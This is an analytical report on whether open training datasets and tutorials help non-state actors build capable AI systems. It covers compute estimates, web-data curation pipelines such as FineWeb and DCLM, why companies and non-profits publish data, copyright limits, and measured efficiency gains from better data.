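# Open Datasets and Tutorials as a Route for Non-State Actors to Build Capable AI Systems

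## What it takes to build an AI system, and who might try

Companies, universities and volunteers give away much of what goes into building modern artificial intelligence, including training datasets (the text, images or other examples from which a model learns), courses, program code and step-by-step accounts of how they built their own models. Students, engineers and scientists use this material every day, and anyone else with an internet connection can too. For some years, researchers and United Nations bodies have asked whether this openness lets non-state actors build systems that they previously could not. A non-state actor is any person or organisation that is not a government, including hobbyists, multinational companies, criminal gangs and armed groups.

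Whether non-state actors can build capable AI systems from open datasets and tutorials depends heavily on what else they need, which is easiest to see from how a model is built.

### From dataset to working system

A language model starts as a very large set of random numbers, called weights or parameters. The builders collect text, clean it and split it into tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. A program runs the tokens through the model, which predicts each next token. The program then compares the prediction with the real text and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Over billions or trillions of tokens, the weights come to capture grammar, facts and much of what appears to be reasoning. This first and most expensive stage is called pretraining. Builders train image models on pictures in much the same way.

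A freshly pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as answering a question, so the builders fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller dataset that shows the behaviour they want. Many then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task repeatedly and the training strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. Finally, someone connects the model to ordinary software, such as a chat window or a camera feed, to make a working system.

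*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) listed hardware, talent, code and data as inputs that governments might one day want to monitor. Data and code spread easily because they are files that cost almost nothing to copy, whereas hardware is physical and somebody has to buy or rent it. Talent falls in between, since people can write down part of what they know, but the rest is tacit knowledge, skill that comes only from practice or from working with others. The paper also noted that hardware could be expensive for an attacker to obtain, while other researchers often reproduced new algorithms within days or weeks.

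People in the field noticed the same imbalance when companies first began to release big datasets. *Data is the new expensive coal* (2016), an issue of the newsletter Import AI, welcomed the video dataset YouTube-8M and the text dataset WikiText, but compared data to coal, which is of little use without a power station. It quoted Nando de Freitas of Google DeepMind, who estimated that £20,000 bought three machines for AI research, while companies typically ran experiments on hundreds or thousands. Those prices are out of date, but data is still of little use without the computers to process it.

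### Putting a number on the computing

Computing power is also the easiest of the four inputs to measure. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the total for a training run is roughly

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

EleutherAI's *Transformer Math*, an online explainer, divides the six operations per weight for each token into two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. In the forward pass, the computer multiplies by each weight and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. In the backward pass, it works out how the error depends on each weight and on the signals that pass between layers, and each of these calculations takes another two operations. This arithmetic is used to plan training runs, and Farhadi and Pratt (2026) teach it to university students, for a single weight, in lecture slides that anyone can read.

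For a model with 1 billion parameters and a dataset of 20 billion tokens, the rule gives 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. In EleutherAI's companion formula, this total equals the hardware's speed multiplied by its running time. A chip that sustained 10¹⁴ operations a second would therefore need 1.2 million seconds, about two weeks.

Real models are much larger. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on preparing multilingual training data, applies the rule to a range of recent models. For a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens, the estimate is 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, 150 times the small example. For Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, it is 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 14,000 times the small example. The estimate counts only the parameters that are active for any one token. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters but only 13 billion active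 ones, so its estimated total is 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than that of Qwen3-8B.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses the same rule of six operations per parameter per token for fine-tuning, counting a token again each time the training passes over it. By the same accounting, reinforcement learning requires about ten, because the model must first generate its attempts and a reference copy must then compute their probability. Each of these steps adds a forward pass before the ordinary training step.

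None of this covers failed runs, trial experiments or the labour of preparing the data. The rule also doesn't distinguish junk text from good prose, which is a large omission in a discussion of datasets.

### What counts as capable

"Capable" covers a wide range of AI systems. A narrow system does one job, such as recognising vehicles in images. A general language model can write, translate, answer questions and produce code. Frontier models, at the far end of the range, are the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

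Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is presumed to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. By the six-fold rule, a model with 1 billion parameters reaches that threshold at about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy, since a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train is still narrow if it can only transcribe speech, play chess or model the weather. According to a footnote, an earlier draft included several models below 10²³ FLOP among its reference examples, but the Commission judged them unrepresentative because academic groups and research non-profits had trained them purely for research.

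A regulator's threshold is a poor guide to harm, however. A small system that does one thing well may be more useful to an attacker than a mediocre chatbot, and far easier to make. *Algorithms and Terrorism* (2021), a joint report by the UN's crime research institute (UNICRI) and its counter-terrorism centre (UNCCT), gives the example of TensorFlow, a free software library that lets users build a simple object detector, or even a face recogniser, without sophisticated skills or computers.

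### Who the builders are

Non-state actors differ in money, skill and intent, and a finding about one group often fails to carry over to another.

| Group | Money for computing | Skill in AI | Usual intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists and volunteers | A home computer, some rented time | Beginner to expert | Learning, sharing |
| University groups and small laboratories | Grants, shared or donated machines | High | Research |
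| Companies | Start-up budgets to billions | High, and they can hire more | Profit |
| Criminal gangs | Very uneven | Mostly users of other people's tools | Fraud, theft, extortion |
| Armed and terrorist groups | Uneven, with many rival uses for it | Usually low | Violence, propaganda, recruitment |

The table's rows are approximate, since a lone attacker has a hobbyist's budget and skills but a terrorist's intent, and a gang with enough cash can hire a specialist. Separating the groups still helps readers avoid a common mistake. When a university laboratory trains a good model from public data, it shows what skilled people with grants and machines can do, but it is much weaker evidence of what a gang can do. *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) defines misuse as deliberately using a technology in ways its creators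 did not intend and would find undesirable or harmful. Most of what hobbyists, universities and companies do with open data is what its publishers hoped for, so it is not misuse under this definition.

UNICRI and UNCCT treat a threat as intention combined with capability, and they say that access to a technology is not enough if a group lacks the capacity to exploit it. They also describe a way around this that requires only money, which is to pay someone who has access to a system. In 2020 a digital rights activist reportedly paid 16,000 roubles, about 200 dollars, to someone advertising access to Moscow's facial recognition system, and received a detailed report of her own movements.

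### Three routes to a capable system

Building is one of three ways to get hold of a capable system, and it asks the most of the actor.

The easiest way to use a capable AI system is through a hosted model, which people can reach only through the developer's website or programming interface. The user needs an account and some skill at giving instructions. The developer keeps the weights and so retains some control. Brundage and colleagues, who called this arrangement "central access", noted that a provider could limit the speed of use and forbid malicious purposes in its terms. They also noted that an outsider may be able to extract the underlying technology by sending the model enough queries.

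Someone who wants to escape the provider's control can adapt an open-weight model instead. Developers usually release the weights without the training data, and anyone can download them, run the model on private machines and fine-tune it for a new purpose. This takes some data, computing power and skill, but another organisation has already paid for the pretraining.

Training from open data means doing that pretraining oneself. The builder downloads a dataset, finds or writes the code, obtains the machines and completes the training run. This lets the builder decide what the model learns and avoid inheriting refusals from anyone else's fine-tuning. The work is demanding for a general language model but can be easy for a narrow system, which is one reason sweeping statements about "AI" in this area tend to be wrong in some cases.

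Open datasets and tutorials are relevant to more than training a model from scratch. People also publish small datasets for fine-tuning, and a tutorial may teach adaptation instead of pretraining. A free course could therefore greatly help a malicious group that only adapts an existing model.

### Where the worry came from

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 26-author report that grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, argued that AI systems do tasks cheaply, that one system can be used for many attacks, and that the technology spreads easily. It therefore predicted that more actors would become able to carry out familiar attacks. The part most relevant to datasets and tutorials is a diagram in an appendix that relates how openly an achievement is shared to the skill needed to reproduce it. Reproducing an achievement from only a vague description takes great skill.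 Pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-ordinary language) lowers the requirement, and source code, trained models and tutorials lower it further.

That is plausible, but the diagram is a sketch that isn't based on measurements, and Brundage and colleagues listed as an open question how much skill and computing each kind of shared information saves. The diagram also puts trained models and tutorials at the same level. Someone who has the trained model may hardly need the tutorial, so the diagram cannot show how much tutorials or datasets contribute on their own.

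Three years later, UNICRI and UNCCT discussed the same theme as "democratization", the process by which a technology that once required great resources and expertise becomes usable by almost anyone. They polled 27 specialists at a meeting on their draft: 44% thought malicious use of AI for terrorist purposes was very likely, 56% somewhat likely, and none unlikely. The group was small and invited, and the question was about using AI, which is much easier than building it.

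The same specialists' ratings of three fictional scenarios are more informative. In one, terrorists sabotage a vaccine programme, partly with a password-guessing network trained on stolen passwords. In another, they fly drones that carry commercial face-recognition software. In the third, they order forged passports from a criminal group that makes them with AI. The specialists rated the likelihood of each scenario from 0 to 5, giving the passports 3.8, the sabotage 3.1 and the drones 2.8. The scenarios differ in many ways, so the scores are weak evidence about whether terrorists would buy AI or build it. Still, the terrorists in the scenario rated most likely build no AI, and the only dataset that the scenarios describe as training material is stolen. UNICRI and UNCCT concluded that terrorist use of AI was not yet a developed threat, and they passed on a warning that consultants who sell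 protection may benefit from raising alarm.

The most direct attempt to map the problem is a two-phase project that UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, announced in *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025). The first phase, in 2025 and 2026, traces how non-state actors could obtain, develop, repurpose and misuse AI. The second, in 2026, examines whether export controls and other existing arms-control tools could help. UNIDIR complained that earlier debate had mostly reduced the subject to autonomous weapons falling into the wrong hands. It chose two case studies, the conversion of commercial drones for combat and the malicious use of language models, because their demands for computing, data, talent and money differ. Lopez Conte (2026), published by UNIDIR that November in *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, examines why policy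 has not kept up with the spread of open AI among malicious groups.

### What would have to be true

The worry about open datasets and tutorials is narrower than the general worry about AI misuse. It depends on four linked claims, all of which must be true.

1. The material is public. A paper may describe a dataset that its makers never released, or come with code that lacks the settings needed to make it work.
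2. It supplies what the actor was missing. Free text does little for a group whose problem is a shortage of machines.
3. The actor can use it. A recipe that a doctoral student follows in a week may defeat a gang with no programmer.
4. The result beats what the actor could get otherwise, whether from a hosted model, an open-weight download or a seller on a criminal forum.

Much of the early literature focuses on the first and third claims. The fourth gets less attention and is probably the hardest to establish. The marginal effect of a released dataset or tutorial is how much it adds to what an actor could already do. Even an excellent dataset may have almost no marginal effect for actors who can download a better model than they could train on the dataset.

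## What public datasets contain and what work they save

Anyone can read the open web for free, so a dataset made from it contains little that was ever secret. Downloading one mostly saves work, because someone has already collected the pages, removed menus, formatting, duplicates and junk, and picked the text worth training on. This work is usually called curation, and it takes more computing than a newcomer might expect.

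Hugging Face, which runs a popular website for sharing models and datasets, has documented the process unusually well. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) explains how the team built FineWeb-Edu, a collection of 1.3 trillion tokens of educational English text, and how much text each step removed.

### From web pages to training text

Curation starts with a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it reaches. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own, but running a large crawler takes a lot of money and expertise, so most public datasets start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), the archive holds over 300 billion pages and grows by 3 to 5 billion a month. It leaves out pages that require a login, including much of social media. The FineWeb dataset draws on all 96 Common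 Crawl snapshots available when it was built.

The next step is to extract readable text from the saved pages. Common Crawl offers a ready-made text version, but it is full of menus and boilerplate, so the team extracted the text again from the raw pages with an open-source program. This took more computing but produced better test models. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) reached the same conclusion in *DataComp-LM* while building a rival dataset, DCLM-Baseline. They also found an extractor that worked about as well as that program and ran eight times as fast. Their extraction of all Common Crawl data from before 2023 produced 240 trillion tokens, which fill 370 terabytes even when compressed. Someone who downloads the finished dataset doesn't have to handle that much data.

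Pages with program code need extra care because ordinary extraction often garbles or truncates it. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report by the chip maker NVIDIA, describes a slower method. NVIDIA rendered each page in a text-only browser, had a language model remove the boilerplate while leaving code and formulas unchanged, and then filtered out pages that weren't really about programming.

The next step is to apply filters that take little compute. The FineWeb team removed pages from blocklisted adult sites, kept only text that a small classifier gave a score of at least 0.65 for being English, and removed pages with too much repetition or other signs of poor quality. About 36 trillion tokens remained. Li and colleagues extracted 240 trillion tokens from a slightly shorter period, which suggests that most of the raw text had gone by this point, although the two teams counted tokens differently.

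Deduplication sounds mechanical, but it gave the team the most trouble. Their method, MinHash, breaks each page into overlapping runs of five words and applies 112 hash functions, each of which boils the page down to one number. The chance that two pages get the same number from a given function is roughly the share *s* of their five-word runs that they have in common. The program groups the numbers into 14 buckets of eight and treats two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one bucket. The chance of this is

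1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

which comes to about 5% for pages that share half their runs, 77% for three quarters and over 99.9% for nine tenths. The program then keeps one page, chosen at random, from each group of duplicates.

At first the team removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots together, working back from the newest. That cut 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion and hardly improved the test models. To find out why, they took a 2013 snapshot that had lost about 90% of its text and trained one model on what was left and another on what they had removed. The removed text was better. The remaining text had more advertisements, lists of keywords and broken formatting, probably because good pages stay online and appear again in later snapshots. So the team deduplicated each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens and gave better models. People who download the dataset avoid a mistake they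 could easily have made if they had built their own, even if they don't know about it.

The team then looked for more filters by comparing over 50 properties of pages in a good sample and a bad one. They tested 16 candidate rules and kept three. One drops a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation. These three rules and most of the rules from C4, an older Google dataset, reduced the total to 15 trillion tokens. Hugging Face masked email and public IP addresses, then released the dataset as FineWeb.

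FineWeb-Edu is the part of FineWeb that passes one further filter, a classifier trained to recognize educational pages. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, rated 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, with school-level knowledge as the standard. The team trained a much smaller classifier on 410,000 of these ratings and tested it on the other 50,000. Running it over all of FineWeb took 6,000 hours of NVIDIA H100 time. Keeping only pages that scored 3 or more removed about 91% of a dataset that was already clean by the standards of its day, leaving 1.3 trillion tokens.

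Li and colleagues made a similar cut with an even simpler classifier. They trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of which were examples of good text, taken from a set of chatbot instructions and a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. They kept the top 10% of documents, which gave them DCLM-Baseline, with 3.8 trillion tokens. They also found that human judgements of quality were little help in choosing training text, so a builder can't safely rely on common sense instead of experiments.

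The last step is mixing web text with sources such as code, mathematics and encyclopaedias. This step discards little, but finding good proportions takes more test runs. When Li and colleagues replaced a third of the web text with Wikipedia, books, code and similar material, models trained on weaker web datasets improved, while those trained on DCLM-Baseline got slightly worse. FineWeb-Edu contains only web text, so its users have to do their own mixing or copy a published recipe. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a recipe with 19 categories, in which web text makes up about 49% of the first 15 trillion tokens and 38% of the last 5 trillion. NVIDIA's ClimbMix, a 400-billion-token dataset from 2025, is already mixed. NVIDIA grouped documents by topic and trained small models on many combinations of the groups to find a good one.

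Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 models to test their choices, using an estimated 80,000 H100-hours. The classifier's 6,000 hours bring the total to 86,000, or nearly ten years on a single chip. That excludes staff time and the ordinary processors that did much of the extraction and deduplication. People who download the dataset pay for none of this computing or labor. Hugging Face also published the processing code and the test models, so others can repeat or change the steps.

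*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that a released dataset is useful only to people who can store and handle it. Text datasets are fairly easy to store and handle. The paper describes the Pile, an earlier collection of 1,346 gigabytes, as relatively easy to host. At roughly four bytes a token, FineWeb-Edu would take up about 5 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive, and few small builders need all of it. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens would use about 1.5% of the set. For builders at that scale, the supply of general English text is no longer the obstacle.

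### Who publishes the data, and why

In the 2010s, many of the best-known public datasets came from large companies and consisted of labelled images or videos. Google's Open Images and YouTube-8M, both released in 2016, supplied labels for about nine million images and eight million videos. Image classifiers of that period learned mainly from labelled examples, and the labels were the expensive part of a dataset. Language models learn by predicting the next word, so they don't need labels. Most of the cost therefore moved from labelling to curation, which made it possible for small organisations to produce datasets too.

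EleutherAI, a research group that began as a volunteer collective, released the Pile in 2020. The Pile combined filtered web text with books, scientific papers, code and other sources. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit in Seattle, later released Dolma, which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes as the full pretraining dataset of the institute's first OLMo models. Universities did much of the work on DCLM, although Apple and the Toyota Research Institute also took part.

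| Dataset | Publisher | Size in tokens | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Non-profits, universities and volunteers** | | | |
| Common Crawl | Non-profit foundation | Probably over 100 trillion | Raw web pages |
| The Pile | EleutherAI | About 0.3 trillion | Web, books, papers, code |
| Dolma | AI2 | 3 trillion | Web and selected sources |
| DCLM-Baseline | Universities, with non-profits and companies | 3.8 trillion | Strictly filtered web text |
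| HPLT 3.0 | European research project | 30 trillion | Web text in almost 200 languages |
| **Companies** | | | |
| RedPajama-V2 | Together | 30 trillion | Web text with quality labels |
| FineWeb | Hugging Face | 15 trillion | Filtered English web text |
| FineWeb-Edu | Hugging Face | 1.3 trillion | Educational part of FineWeb |
| Common Corpus | Pleias | 2 trillion | Public-domain and openly licensed text |
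| Nemotron-CC | NVIDIA | 6.3 trillion | English web text, partly rewritten by models |
| ClimbMix | NVIDIA | 0.4 trillion | Ready-mixed text |

The sizes are poor guides to usefulness, since a strict filter makes a dataset smaller and often better.

Oepen, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) think HPLT 3.0 (2025) is probably the largest publicly available multilingual collection of pretraining data. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026), which also surveys other open collections of Chinese text, notes that HPLT 3.0 draws on Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. Groups working in languages other than English now have far more data to start from, although the amount and quality still vary widely between languages.

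NVIDIA has become the most prolific corporate publisher of open datasets. TechDefused's *NVIDIA releases open AI models and datasets to speed development* reports that the company's open collection contains 10 trillion language training tokens, and NVIDIA says it has more than 250 datasets on Hugging Face. With *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, the company added 173 billion tokens of fresh code from GitHub, several sets of legal text and fine-tuning data.

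NVIDIA gives data away because it sells the machines that people train on. It gains a possible customer whenever someone new starts training, whereas a company that sells models would help its rivals by publishing its training data. NVIDIA vice president Kari Briski told reporters, according to Gizmodo, that with the best development platform people will "choose our platform, choose our GPU". Another reason is that NVIDIA uses the Nemotron project to learn how to design its next chips, software and networks, according to the company's *Nemotron's Open Secret* (2025).

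Hugging Face said it wanted to narrow the gap between what companies and the public know about data curation. It also hosts other people's models and datasets, so it gains when they have more to share. Pleias, a French start-up, trains its own models on Common Corpus. Stasenko and Langlais argue in *Announcing Common Corpus* that open models lack transparency about the source and amount of their training data. Academics who release datasets tend to want fair experiments. Li and colleagues fixed the training recipe and varied only the data so that other researchers could tell whether a curation method worked.

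All of these publishers want their data to spread, and they have little reason to ask who is downloading it.

### Instruction examples, reasoning traces and synthetic text

For fine-tuning, builders need instruction datasets, which pair requests with good answers. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper from Pleias and several European universities, describes two models pretrained on Wikipedia and on educational PDFs. Neither could produce valid answers to multiple-choice questions until the team fine-tuned them on 99,679 public conversations and about 40,000 practice questions.

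Reasoning traces show the working as well as the answer. A stronger model usually generates them, and training on its output is called distillation. OpenThoughts, a public set of 1.2 million examples, is one of the few with detailed documentation of the experiments behind it.

Both are kinds of synthetic data, meaning text written by models. Models now also write a good deal of pretraining text. NVIDIA says that 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens in Nemotron-CC are synthetic. For one newer NVIDIA dataset, a program extracts factual statements from Wikipedia articles, and an open-weight Qwen model turns each statement, with its surrounding text, into a quiz question. Other datasets consist of millions of summaries of court cases, or of questions about contract clauses.

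*It's All Training* introduces SYNTH, a dataset that contains no ordinary web text. The Pleias team started from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, most of them from the list that Wikipedia's editors consider vital. Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a first batch of examples, which the team used to fine-tune smaller helper models. One helper wrote questions about a passage, and another wrote the reasoning and the answer. The team repeated this process 100 times for each passage, varying the difficulty, language, style and imagined user, because a single large model tends to repeat the same few phrasings. In a fifth of the cases, the right response was to refuse, hedge or correct the question. The finished dataset has almost 80 billion tokens in eight languages.

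The paper gives an unusually full account of the computing it took. The project used 16,044 H100-hours, close to two years on one chip. Generating text took 10,804 of them and training models took 4,936, and the rest went on fine-tuning, evaluation and a small amount of indexing. The total leaves out 81,264 calls to Gemini, which returned 133 million tokens. The final corpus took 6,144.6 hours to make, about seven times the 843 hours used to pretrain a model with 600 million parameters on SYNTH. Someone who downloads the corpus needs only the computing for training. Publicly funded supercomputers in Europe supplied computing for the project.

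SYNTH draws on so little source material that a model trained on it learns little about anything else. When the team asked their largest model about 600 subjects from outside the source articles, it declined to answer in 67% of cases, compared with 7% for a web-trained model with about as many active parameters. The team also says that the exercises suit small models and that a larger one would need new material, including code and long tasks. SYNTH is a cheap way to teach a small model to answer questions and follow instructions, but it covers much less than the web does.

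### What companies keep back

*What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, lists the ways developers get data: using existing public datasets, crawling the web, drawing on their own products, licensing data from others, paying people to write or label it, and generating it with models. An outsider can use the same public datasets as a company and get much of the same crawled data through Common Crawl, but can get only fragments of the data from the other sources.

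Data from products includes what people type into a chatbot and how they react to the answers. Collecting it requires a popular product, and privacy would make it hard to publish. Licensed text, such as newspaper archives and recent books, usually comes under contracts that don't allow the buyer to pass it on. Examples written by paid experts are expensive, and a company that published them would be giving its rivals training data it had paid for. *It's All Training* reports that many leading laboratories have used their strongest models to build synthetic datasets and have published none of them.

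Public datasets also include practice environments, which are software that sets tasks for reinforcement learning, such as fixing a program, and scores the attempts. They take more work to make than a text file because somebody has to write the task, the setting and a reliable check of the result. More of these environments are now public, since NVIDIA released some with *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and others with *Nemotron 3 Ultra*.

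Open-weight models usually come without their training data, and Li and colleagues note that the documentation for Llama, Mistral and Gemma describes this data only roughly, if at all. Even NVIDIA releases only part of its data for *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, whose model card says that "major portions" of the pretraining corpus are available. Penedo and colleagues write that companies often treat their curation methods as trade secrets.

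Tarkowski (2025), in *Data Governance in Open Source AI*, a white paper written with the Open Source Initiative, calls it a paradox that data is both abundant, since anyone can use the open web, and scarce, because access to private data gives companies an "enormous market advantage". An outside builder does not need private data to train a small model that writes fluent English. Lacking it probably matters more for a model that must carry out long tasks or advise specialists, because companies' user data, expert examples and practice environments are aimed at those abilities.

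### Copyright and licences

The law also limits what publishers are willing to release. Hugging Face offers FineWeb under a licence that lets anyone use the collection if they credit the source, but the copyright in each page remains with its existing owner. *It's All Training* attributes removals of content and confusion over licences to this split. The Pile eventually went offline, and the paper notes that some website owners now take steps to keep their pages out of training data.

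One response is to use only text that is free to share. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes 8 terabytes of such text, assembled as a successor to the Pile by a team that included members of EleutherAI. The Decoder lists scientific papers, American patents, court rulings, British parliamentary debates and out-of-copyright books among its 30 sources. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of about 2 trillion tokens that follows a similar rule.

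That is less than a seventh of FineWeb, and the text is of a different kind. *Releasing the largest multilingual open pretraining dataset* (Willison, 2024) classifies about 46% of Common Corpus as public-domain books, newspapers and Wikisource texts, and another 19% as government, financial and legal documents. Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and other web sources make up under 7%. A builder who strictly respects copyright therefore gets plenty of old books and official prose but fairly little contemporary everyday writing.

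Synthetic data can also be bound by the licences of the models that generated it. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained partly on a public NVIDIA instruction set that was generated in part with Qwen and DeepSeek models. Anyone who trains on that set and distributes the resulting model must also follow the Qwen and DeepSeek licences.

Such terms mainly restrain companies and universities, which publish under their own names, can be sued, and were the least likely to misuse the data. A criminal gang that has downloaded FineWeb has no reason to care about attribution, and if it never releases its model, nobody is likely to find out what data went into it. Copyright does affect every downloader, because it reduces the amount of data that reputable publishers release.

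## How much capability better public data buys

A model trained on well-chosen text reaches a given standard sooner, so a good public dataset saves chip time as well as the labour of curation. Researchers express the saving as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an improvement cuts the training compute needed to reach the same performance:

compute-equivalent gain = compute needed the old way ÷ compute needed the new way

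Training the small model in the first section took 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about two weeks on one chip. If a better dataset let it reach the same test score with 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the gain would be threefold and training would take under five days. The builder could also train for the full two weeks and get a model that would have taken six weeks on the old data.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) offers a rough way to convert compute gains into capability. It combines 1,324 test scores from 179 models into one capability scale, then uses three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how capability rises with compute. On average, capability rises by 0.168 times the natural logarithm of the factor by which compute increases. A gain of 3, equivalent to tripling compute, therefore adds about 0.18 points rather than tripling capability. That is about the difference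 between the original GPT-4 (1.60) and its successor, GPT-4o (1.77).

The gain can also change with the size of the compute budget. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore define it as a function *f*, where a model trained the old way with compute *C* performs as well as one trained the new way with *C*/*f*(*C*). Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, compares two improvements in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. One gives a gain of 2 at every budget, and the other gives a gain of 2 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 1,000 at 10²⁵, so measurements taken only at 10¹⁵ can't distinguish them.

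### Old and new data, old and new recipes

The most direct comparison of better data with other improvements appeared in 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers picked one open dataset and one open recipe, meaning a model design with its training procedure and settings, then trained models using combinations of the two. The recipes ranged from OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 to AI2's OLMo-2. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, had about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, was selected from far larger web crawls using more elaborate filters.

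They used five budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, the largest of which would take 28 hours on the chip from the first section. At each budget they looked for the best balance between parameters and tokens. They also tuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. They scored the finished models on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

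At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from 2019 data to 2025 data gave a 12.0-fold gain, and changing the recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. Compounded over six years, these are annual gains of 1.51-fold for data and 1.24-fold for recipes.

The two factors multiply to 44, but going from the 2019 data and recipe to the 2025 pair saved much less compute. The experimenters put the joint gain at a factor of 1.57 a year, which compounds to about 15 over the six years. They describe the two effects as mostly independent because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores, but that independence evidently doesn't extend to compute savings. If both factors were measured from the 2019 pair, the new data saves a factor of 12 for someone with the old recipe but only about 4 for someone who already has the new one. Data still saves more than the recipe, since the new recipe saves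 a factor of only about 1.25 for someone who already has the new data. A newcomer today can download both, so 15 is the better measure of the total gain since 2019.

Newer datasets weren't always better. Models trained on the Pile did worse than those trained on OpenWebText, probably because the Pile's patents, court opinions and scientific papers help little with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The experimenters expect the Pile to do better at larger budgets, where OpenWebText would run out of text. Models trained on different data would also have done better on a programming test.

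They also caution that each of the 49 combinations in the full grid was trained only once, although the curves behind the main figures use at least three runs. They think limited tuning leaves more uncertainty than their error bars show, and that a different choice of dataset or recipe for a given year could shift the results. They left out synthetic text and examples written by experts. Most of the datasets are different selections from Common Crawl, and selecting more carefully from the same pages can yield only limited gains.

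### The nanochat swap

A change of dataset in a popular open-source project gives a second measurement. Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), a program for training a small chatbot, has a public contest to match GPT-2's score on CORE, which combines 22 tests, in the least time on eight H100 chips. In early March 2026 the project switched from FineWeb-Edu to NVIDIA's ClimbMix, and the record fell from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, a 1.37-fold gain in speed.

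The two records differ in more than their datasets. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, the notes that accompany the contest, the older record came from a model with 26 layers trained on 8.25 tokens per parameter, and the newer one came from a model with 24 layers trained on 9.5 tokens per parameter. The instructions for the newer run also include training a tokenizer on the new text, and the two records used versions of the code a month apart. Better data may have allowed the smaller model to reach the target, but the times alone can't show how much of the gain came from the data.

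The contest's first record-setting model, from January, had 24 layers, like the ClimbMix model, but was trained on FineWeb-Edu with 12 tokens per parameter. The ClimbMix model needed 9.5, which suggests a gain of about 1.26 times. This comparison is also flawed, because the January run used more precise arithmetic and a different batch size (the amount of text the model processes before each update).

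Luck also played a part. Andrej Karpathy, who runs the project, trained the new model seven times and got scores from 0.251 to 0.268 against a target of 0.2565. Three runs missed the target, and without the best run the average would have missed it too. The previous record had scored 0.2602, so the older model was probably slightly better. A gain of 1.2 to 1.4 seems a fair estimate.

ClimbMix is a useful improvement on FineWeb-Edu, which was already heavily filtered. The gain from switching was also larger than the contest's others that winter. Two earlier records had together cut the time by a factor of 1.10, and the next one, based on code changes that an AI system found by itself, cut it by a factor of 1.12. But Karpathy had already tried FineWeb, DCLM and OLMo data, all of which gave worse results, before another contributor found that ClimbMix worked.

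Changes to code can achieve far more than this. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, classified the entries in a similar contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants train a model with 124 million parameters on a fixed text until its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, falls to a target level. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 people submitted 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold reduction.

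A shorter training time doesn't necessarily mean fewer FLOP, however, because code that keeps a chip busier or uses less precise arithmetic finishes sooner without doing fewer operations. The contestants also spent almost two years tuning for a single small model, and some of their tricks may not work elsewhere. A builder who pays by the hour saves money whether the code does fewer operations or just runs them faster, and the winning code is public, like the datasets.

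### The case for algorithms

Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained tiny models, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and swapped individual improvements in and out.

Most improvements were small. The team undid four refinements to the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, and lost a factor of only 1.33. They had expected 3.43, based on multiplying the separate estimates for each refinement. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in a Model T. Testing parts one at a time can therefore exaggerate what each contributed. Similarly, the separate gains for data and recipes in the 2026 experiment multiply to more than the joint gain.

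Two bigger changes account for most of the progress, and both improve efficiency more as compute budgets grow. One is the move to transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. Transformers were about 6 times as efficient as LSTMs at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The team extrapolated from there to much larger budgets.

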